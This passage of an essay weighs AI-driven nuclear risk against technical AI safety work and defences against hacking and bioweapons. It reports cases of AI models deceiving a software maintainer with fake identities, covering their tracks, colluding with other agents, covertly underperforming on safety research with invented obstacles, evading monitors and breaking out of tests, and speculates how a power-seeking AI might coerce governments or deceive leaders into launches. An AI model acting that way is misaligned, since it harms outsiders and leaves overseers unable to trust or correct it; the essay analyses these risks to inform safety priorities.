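The height matters because rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. The most important ingredient is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. The soot warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot further, and less light reaches the ground. The land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Smoke and nitrogen oxides also destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground.

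*Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter study of a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The researchers assumed that the war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In their model, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the disruption lasted about six years. Because they assumed the amount of soot, the study is not evidence that such a war would produce that much.

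Cold makes crops ripen later and some regions unsuitable for farming. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, cites work by Xia and colleagues, who combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries. They found that 5 million tonnes of soot would reduce the calories from major crops by 7% on average over the first five years, and that 150 million tonnes would reduce them by around 90% in the third and fourth years. Even the 7% fall would be larger than any the United Nations has recorded since 1961. Xia and colleagues assumed that food exporters would stop exporting, which would spread the famine to places that rely on imports.

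### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put that much there. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally been sceptical.

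Ross links this split to nuclear strategy. If smoke from an enemy's burning cities would starve the attacker too, a first strike becomes "self-assured destruction". But the weapons laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a first strike possible. Ross is plainly more sympathetic to the university scientists but does not consider either side politically neutral. Both sides' interests are a reason to check their assumptions, but they are not evidence about how cities burn.

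Both sides have weak assumptions. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated an explosion and its fire in detail and predicted that less soot would form and spread. But they simulated the area around a country club in Atlanta, as *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* points out, and that area probably has much less to burn than a dense city centre. Most studies with global climate models start by assuming a certain amount of smoke at a certain height, although both are in dispute.

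Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, as the models predict. But even the larger of these fires sent up only about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount that Xia and colleagues studied, and forests burn differently from cities.

The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how severe a nuclear winter would be. It was most uncertain about the fires and their smoke, and about how ecosystems and societies would respond. Historical city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire safety have changed, and nobody knows how well firefighters would cope after a nuclear attack. The committee also criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today. Some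 had assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Fallout was outside the committee's remit, so its review does not cover all the environmental harm.

The committee wanted government agencies to fund a coordinated comparison of models. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist and a leading nuclear winter researcher, complained in CISAC's announcement of an October lecture at Stanford University, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that no federal agency had set up a research programme. He added that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, though doing so would be a fairly cheap way to narrow the dispute. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

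Until then, even a sceptic should give the high estimates some weight. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, about 360 million people die directly and 5.3 billion die from famine. Someone who gave the famine estimate a one in five chance of being right, and otherwise expected no famine, would still expect about a billion deaths from hunger, nearly three times as many as from the explosions.

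### How deaths rise with the number of warheads

The next table gives Xia and colleagues' scenarios. A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The famine column shows the number of people who would not have enough food to survive by the end of the second year if international food trade stops and people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock.

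| Warheads used on urban targets | Yield of each, in kilotons | Soot, in million tonnes | Direct deaths | Famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

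All the scenarios except the last are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, warheads hit the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The scenarios with 250 warheads resemble those in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019), which estimated 50 to 125 million direct deaths and 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot. The paper projected that the two countries would have 400 to 500 weapons between them by 2025. Kristensen and colleagues count 360, so the two countries could not yet fight the war that uses 500.

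Each extra warhead adds fewer famine deaths as the number of warheads grows. Going from 100 to 250 small warheads adds about 4.5 million deaths per extra warhead. Going from 250 to 500 larger ones adds about 1.7 million per warhead, and going from 500 to 4,400 adds about 700,000. These figures are rough, because the last step also changes which countries are at war. But there is reason to expect some flattening, because attackers would run out of large, dense cities, and the National Academies committee noted that once smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little extra sunlight.

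Because of this shape, cutting a large arsenal would reduce famine deaths by a smaller percentage than it reduces warheads. If 500 warheads exploded over cities instead of 4,400, a reduction of almost 90%, famine deaths would fall by only about half, and 2.5 billion people would still starve. A 10% reduction from 4,400 would lower famine deaths by about 6%, or roughly 300 million people. Cuts to a large arsenal can therefore be very valuable, but a nuclear war would still be a catastrophe unless states went down to a few dozen usable warheads or avoided cities.

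Cutting warheads saves lives only if those warheads would otherwise have exploded. The nine nuclear states have 4,012 deployed warheads, fewer than the largest scenario requires, and they intend many of those for military targets. The National Academies committee proposed smaller scenarios, the largest with 2,000 warheads and the others with 400, 150 and one. An AI that caused a sudden launch could not use weapons in storage, so scrapping those would do little to limit the damage, while taking deployed warheads out of service would do more.

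The harm depends on the warheads' yield and targets as well as their number. With 250 warheads, raising the yield from 15 to 100 kilotons more than doubles the famine deaths. Missile silos in open country have much less around them to burn than cities do. If an AI deceived a president into ordering a strike, the strike would probably follow existing military plans, so plans that spared cities could save many lives. Such plans would offer less protection against an AI that controlled the weapons and could choose its own targets.

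The harm from a nuclear war can depend on where it happens, not only on the size of the arsenals. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports climate modelling by Zhihong Zhuo's team at the University of Quebec in Montreal, which found that a fairly small war in the tropics could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

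People's behaviour after the war could change the famine figures more than most arms cuts would. Xia and colleagues calculated that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally around the world, wasted none and ate all the crops that now feed livestock. Such cooperation after a nuclear war is hard to imagine, but it means the 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario would result from politics as well as from the cold. Preparing resilient food supplies is therefore an alternative to arms cuts for lowering the death toll.

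If the sceptics are right about soot, direct deaths are the better guide. These also rise more slowly as arsenals grow, with each extra warhead between 500 and 4,400 adding about 50,000 deaths. Including famine raises that figure to about 775,000. The soot dispute therefore changes the value of removing a warhead by a factor of around fifteen, which is more than enough to change whether nuclear work or AI safety work ranks higher.

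### Would a power-seeking AI want a nuclear war?

A nuclear war would destroy much of what an AI needs. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to install them. Making new chips requires a supply chain spanning many countries. In a passage on disease quoted by The Sociable, the RAND team expected that this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Explosions would also damage the equipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down power and water systems far from the blasts.

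This is a strong argument because it rests on the same reasoning that makes people worry about AI takeover. A nuclear war would destroy much of the money, computing capacity and influence that Carlsmith expected a capable AI to seek. An AI that wanted those things should try to capture the world's industry intact.

The argument assumes the AI expects to have a future. An AI that believed its developers were about to delete or retrain it might think it had little to lose, especially if the confusion of a war gave it some chance of escaping. The argument also assumes the AI can foresee the consequences of its actions. A less capable system might start a crisis to distract its overseers and wrongly expect it to stay small.

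Some uses of nuclear weapons would leave the AI's infrastructure intact. The most obvious is coercion, since a successful threat destroys nothing. But a government that knew the AI depended on the electricity grid would have reason to doubt a threat to destroy the grid. The threat would be more believable if the AI could limit the damage to one region, or if it were facing deletion anyway.

An AI might also want to remove a rival, such as a hostile government or a competing AI project. A few warheads could do that and leave most of the world's industry intact, provided nobody retaliated. But the target's surviving forces or its allies would probably retaliate, and an AI that had provoked two nuclear states into fighting would have little control over when they stopped. To try this, it would have to be very confident that the war would stay limited, or willing to gamble on it.

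AI systems would have less reason to avoid war as they came to depend less on people. If robots could run the mines, power stations and chip factories, an AI could lose much of human industry and rebuild. This is close to the fourth item on Vermeer's list, the ability to continue without humans. But such an AI would probably have better options than nuclear weapons, such as a disease that killed people without destroying machinery. Nuclear weapons might still be useful against military bases or isolated survivors, as in the combined attack the RAND team described.

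The essay *When Bits Split Atoms* argues that nuclear weapons would be the easiest tool for an early, weaker AI to use, because they already exist. An AI that wanted to use an engineered disease would have to get someone to design, make and release it. Nuclear states have already built the warheads and missiles and trained the crews, so a convincing deception might be enough to cause a launch.

Existing nuclear weapons make an attack easier, but an AI would still have to get past the codes, crews and independent sensors that guard them. An early AI, which would have the fewest alternatives to nuclear weapons, would also depend most on human industry and so suffer most from a large nuclear war. For such an AI, threats or a last attempt to avoid being shut down are therefore more plausible than a planned destruction of the world's cities. If the essay's argument is right, though, nuclear safeguards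 are most urgent in the next few years, before AI systems have easier ways to take power.

Experiments so far provide little evidence about whether a power-seeking AI would want to use nuclear weapons. In a King's College London study discussed in AI Frontiers, language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises. But the models were managing a crisis in a game and had no data centres to lose, so the result is weak evidence of what an AI would do to gain power for itself. It is more relevant to leaders who ask a model for advice in a real crisis.

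An AI's self-interest would not stop a faulty warning system from reporting a harmless signal as an attack, or a government from launching first because it fears AI has exposed its submarines.

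## How much of the risk would technical AI safety work remove?

Nobody yet knows whether a power-seeking AI would choose nuclear weapons, but developers could make the question irrelevant by building AI that does not seek power against their wishes. Such an AI would not use nuclear weapons, bioweapons, hacking or blackmail to take over. The strongest reason to put AI work first is that misalignment is the common cause of all these dangers.

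### One cause, many tools

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned AI is certain to exist and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with nuclear weapons, a 4% chance with engineered diseases and a 5% chance by other means. Work that halves the chance of such an AI existing would halve all three risks. Perfect nuclear safeguards would remove only the nuclear risk, reducing the total by a tenth, or by less if the AI switched to another method.

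People who guard one at a time against the tools an AI might use also have to know what those tools are. A capable AI might find one that no expert has considered, and safety work lowers that risk before anyone identifies the tool.

Technical AI safety work also has practical advantages. The few companies that build the most capable AI systems can change how they train them without a treaty. They can also test a model thousands of times and correct it, whereas nobody can run repeated trials of a nuclear war.

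How much of the nuclear risk this work would remove depends on two numbers:

Share removed = M × E

How much risk technical AI safety work would remove depends on what share of AI-driven nuclear risk comes from misaligned AI and how much of that share the work would eliminate. Nobody has measured either number. If misaligned AI accounted for 40% of the risk, for example, and safety work eliminated half of that, the work would remove 20% of the total. Even perfect alignment would leave the other 60%, though making AI systems more reliable would reduce that part by a smaller amount.

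A low M alone would not justify putting nuclear work first, because technical AI safety research would also reduce the risk of AI takeovers that involve no nuclear weapons.

### What the work consists of

Developers use training to try to give a model the goals they intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, taught two models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. If such training worked fully, an AI would not try to deceive a president or break into a launch system, even given the chance.

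Tests for dangerous behaviour put a model in a situation where it could do something forbidden and record what it does. They can prevent a nuclear catastrophe only if someone acts on the results, for example by retraining the model or keeping it away from military networks.

Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model to find out what drives its behaviour. It would be most useful against an AI that behaved well until it had a real opportunity to take power, because behavioural tests might never expose such an AI. An easier but less dependable method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

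Companies use all this information to decide whether and how to release a model. They can delay it, restrict who may use it or cancel it, which gives a dangerous AI fewer ways to reach leaders and nuclear systems. But companies have to run a model to test it, and in 2026 some of the most serious incidents happened during tests.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. One of them was Mythos 5, which Anthropic developed and offers only to selected organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left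 messages offering to collaborate with other AI agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the testers had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Mistakes in some of the instructions also made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, although the model misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

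Mythos 5 used deception without being told to, because it might help finish a task. This is a small example of the mechanism that worried Carlsmith. It also resembles the scenario in which an AI deceives the people in charge of nuclear weapons, since the model was trying to get a person with authority to approve something under false pretences. Fooling a president and several advisers would be much harder, and this attempt failed against one careful programmer. But AISI admitted that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

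Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested for AISI whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. After 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

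Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, even though human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found concluded that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the model carry on.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The models differed more in Anthropic's own replay of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

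The gap between a model's answers and its behaviour is the most worrying result for a government considering using AI near its nuclear forces. Officials could question a model at length about what it must not do, get correct answers, and still not know what it would do halfway through a difficult task.

### Are newer models safer?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

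| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-5.5's perfect score is also less reassuring because the model's main stated reason for holding back was that an attack would be impractical.

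GPT-6 Astra's result could be too high. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool outputs were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

OpenAI got a different result from a test it built after its agents broke out of a secure test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's challenges, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to attack an outsider. The two tests measured somewhat different behaviour, but their results lead to opposite conclusions about whether Astra was safer than its predecessor.

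A perfect test score would not be enough for nuclear purposes, because a single failure could be catastrophic. If a model passes 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all of them about one time in twenty. In general, passing *n* tests without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million realistic tests without a failure.

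Some evidence suggests that the worst behaviour is rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests and training. The search found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic already knew about all four, and the search found no others as severe. But only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and in most of the rest the model probably had no opportunity to do such harm.

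Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the failure common to that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. Monitoring is easier to fix than a model's goals, but it works only if the monitor can recognise misbehaviour.

### An AI that did worse work on safety research

In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless preconditions to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior. One project on sabotage by AI models stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

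OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, but different names, comments and documentation made one version look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety version and about 16% on the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

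Open refusals explain little of this difference. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 points after it also excluded runs in which Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor that checked for a stated intention to hold back would therefore have missed most of the problem.

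OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation for the behaviour, and it found no evidence of a strategy to undermine safety research. Some safety research looks harmful out of context, such as training a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its work. One automatic grader sometimes gave quiet underperformance a higher score than either open refusal or full help, but OpenAI could not establish that this was the cause.

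The effect would be harmful even if the motive were innocent. If the same gap applied to real projects, a laboratory would need about 1.6 times as many attempts to do the same amount of safety work. Researchers might also abandon a good method because an AI had invented an obstacle to it. Thezvi worries more that a misaligned AI could do this deliberately and help make its successors misaligned too. Safety research that relies on AI could then fail when people most need it.

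### Decisions to hold models back

OpenAI has sometimes acted on signs of misalignment despite commercial pressure to move quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. It added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models.

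Bensinger also reports that OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, which gave it a reason not to stop. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was reasonable to worry that models could learn to disable their monitors or evade them completely. He said the company was trying to fix this.

The pauses show that a company can stop work on a model when it sees warning signs, but not that the next model will be better. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a warning that it sometimes tried to evade monitoring, so matching that model was not a very high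 standard. Bensinger quotes Pachocki as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to believe that E is close to 1 today. More safety work could still be worthwhile, because its value depends on how many problems remain and whether people can fix them. If alignment were already reliable, more research would remove very little risk. Large improvements in some tests suggest that training can change behaviour, but nobody knows how well those improvements would hold in a more capable AI with a real chance to take power.

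### The routes that alignment leaves open

A perfectly aligned AI does what its owners intend, so it could help a government plan a nuclear strike. It could also find an enemy's submarines, which could tempt the government to attack first.

Developers can train a model to refuse such work, but a state could demand a version without those limits or build its own. AI companies already have close ties to governments. By August 2025, Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the US Department of Defense and was working with national nuclear laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. This shows that companies will sometimes have to apply their policies to government demands, though it is not evidence that Anthropic's models plan nuclear strikes. A model would also have to refuse openly, because one that quietly did poor work on military tasks, as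 Astra did on safety research, could be dangerous in a warning system.

Warning systems can also fail without any fault in their goals. Safety researchers can make errors rarer, but the whole warning process may be no safer if people respond by checking less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100 ambiguous events and officers catch 99% of those false alarms. They then miss a false alarm in one event in 10,000. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000, but officers come to trust the system and catch only 90% of its false alarms, they still miss one in every 10,000 events.

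Another gap is the developer who takes less care. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot as having disclosed unwanted behaviour by AI agents within a few months. If several developers each have an independent chance *p* of releasing a dangerously misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does so is:

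P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose four careful developers each have a 2% chance of causing an AI-driven nuclear catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is about 17%. If the four careful developers eliminate their risk, 10% remains. If all five halve theirs, the total falls to about 9%. A modest safety method that every developer can afford and will use may therefore reduce the risk more than a perfect one that only the most careful adopt. Publishing safety methods helps more developers adopt them, and rules that apply to everyone would too.

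### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the focus on controlling AI misses the more basic danger. In his talk *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he says the problem is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give to whoever uses it, whether or not it ever got out of control.

Nielsen argues that deep knowledge of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligent AI would speed up discovery and might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. An aligned AI might refuse to reveal it, but armed forces and some open-source developers would not accept such restrictions, and people can remove them cheaply. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin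 Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, but argues that it also brings dangerous capabilities closer by making advanced AI easier to sell, and that work to stop those capabilities from spreading gets too little support because there is no market for it.

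OpenAI's decisions in 2026 give this complaint mixed support. The company paused some model development in August partly to make sure it could monitor its models, so better safety methods might well have let that work go ahead sooner. But it sold GPT-6 Astra despite knowing that the model sometimes tried to evade monitoring. If companies release imperfectly aligned models anyway, less safety research would make those models more dangerous, and perhaps also delay them somewhat.

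Nielsen thinks the best reply is that even if alignment is not enough, institutions can control dangerous equipment, watch for people who want to misuse it, and use advanced AI for defence. Societies have handled many new technologies this way. Nielsen expects this approach to work in the short term but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in capability. Nielsen also points out that experts have badly misjudged such jumps before. For example, Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's senior military adviser, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

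This reply depends on alignment, because people can use AI for defence only if it does that work faithfully. So Nielsen's objection is a better argument against relying on alignment alone than against doing alignment work.

The objection also applies less directly to today's nuclear arsenals than to new weapons. Nuclear warheads are already a known technology, and the nine states that have them have spent decades learning to guard them. Nielsen does worry that simpler bomb designs could one day let many more groups build their own, although a shortage of nuclear material is still an obstacle. For existing weapons, AI mainly adds new ways to get past the guards, mislead leaders or threaten a rival's forces. Stronger nuclear safeguards would protect against the first two whether the AI was misaligned or was obeying someone who wanted a war.

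## Would blocking bioweapons or hacking do more?

If safety research failed, a misaligned AI could seek power by means other than nuclear weapons, and Aird suggested that people might do better to guard against those. Building a nuclear weapon requires scarce material and large industrial plants, so an AI would probably have to take control of a state's weapons. Hacking requires only computers, and making a pathogen requires far less equipment than building a nuclear weapon. Much of what an attacker lacks to make a pathogen is expertise, which AI is increasingly able to supply.

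Hacking and bioweapons might also be more useful to an AI than nuclear weapons. Hacking could get it money, computing capacity and places to hide copies of itself without destroying anything it needed. A disease would leave data centres standing, and RAND considered a combination of diseases a more plausible cause of extinction than nuclear war. Someone who worries mainly about AI takeover or extinction therefore has good reason to put defences against hacking and bioweapons before nuclear work.

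The case is weaker for someone who worries mainly about nuclear catastrophe, because only defences against hacking would block a route to nuclear war.

### Interrupting a biological attack

Olvera explains in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a biological attack requires many steps to succeed in sequence. The attacker has to obtain a pathogen, grow it, keep it stable, test it and release it. If there were seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the attack would succeed less than 1% of the time. Making one step certain would raise that only to about 1.6%. Olvera thinks AI helps mainly with research and planning, so the overall odds stay very low.

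The same arithmetic is less reassuring if AI comes to help with every step. If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of success, all seven would succeed 21% of the time. The calculation also assumes only one try at each step, but a patient attacker could try again.

Defenders can lower the odds by making any of the steps harder. The first way is to limit what AI models will help with. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI companies use software to block suspicious questions, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind vet people who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts are used. These measures make it harder for a person to use AI as a tutor, but they would do less against a misaligned AI, which could use its own knowledge.

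Screening DNA orders works against both human and AI attackers. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. If they refuse the order, the attacker has no starting material. Biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise" to the rules the United States recently imposed on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

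Screening can't stop someone who collects a pathogen from nature, such as anthrax from soil. It may also miss a new design that doesn't resemble a known pathogen, and AI is getting better at producing such designs. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design 16 working viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people.

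After a release, early detection can give people time to isolate the sick and develop treatments. Standard PCR tests find only genetic sequences that people already know to look for, so catching a new pathogen requires broader sequencing of samples from the environment. Such sequencing would help most against a disease that spread widely before it made anyone ill, because hospitals would notice it too late.

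Protective equipment works even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Good masks can let doctors and power station workers keep working, while filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light can clean the air in buildings. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, estimated in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate testing and quarantine by three, and stronger immune defences by one and a half. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18.

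Stopping measles would take a reduction in transmission near the top of Buterin's range of 10 to 20 times, though he thought that range would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an outbreak shrinks only when that number falls below one. Dividing it by 18 would just about achieve this, but dividing it by ten would leave 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. Buterin's factors are also guesses that assume very wide adoption. Smaller reductions would still slow an outbreak and give people more time to respond.

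### How much does AI help a would-be attacker?

AI helps novices a lot in written tests, but the one large laboratory trial found no significant benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, compared novices with access to language models to novices with only the internet. The models raised accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On a test about fixing failed virology experiments, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without it.

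Leading experts averaged 22% on parts of that virology test, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices therefore seem to have got much less out of the models than the models could do alone. An AI planning its own attack would not have that problem, but it would still need people or robots for the physical work.

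The laboratory trial, run by the non-profit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested that physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in which novices attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. About half of the 153 participants, chosen at random, had access to AI, and the rest had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Olvera notes that the AI group did better on individual tasks, and that the trial used a pathogen simpler than influenza and did not cover its release.

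With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It is also out of date, because it used models from mid-2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Many experts had thought the main obstacle was instead hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Newer models may give wrong advice less often, so the same trial might turn out differently today.

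Biological attacks have been rare partly because people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the skill, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. AI could give them some of that skill. A misaligned AI might have the knowledge and the motive but couldn't do the physical work itself. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a bioweapons project by itself or obtained materials for one. But AI agents have already broken into outsiders' computers without permission.

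### OpenAI's models and the hardened network

AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had gotten through the network in every run they completed.

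| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research. They had a connection to the network but no login details, and nobody had planted a weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks. Progress has been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test network, and it succeeded in only 3 of AISI's 10 attempts.

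The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network ran automatic security software, but no person or AI looked for intruders or responded to them. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies use.

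A setup error made the simulation even easier by letting the models reach protected internal services immediately, when AISI had intended them to break into the outer computers first. The December result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test models from both outside and inside the network.

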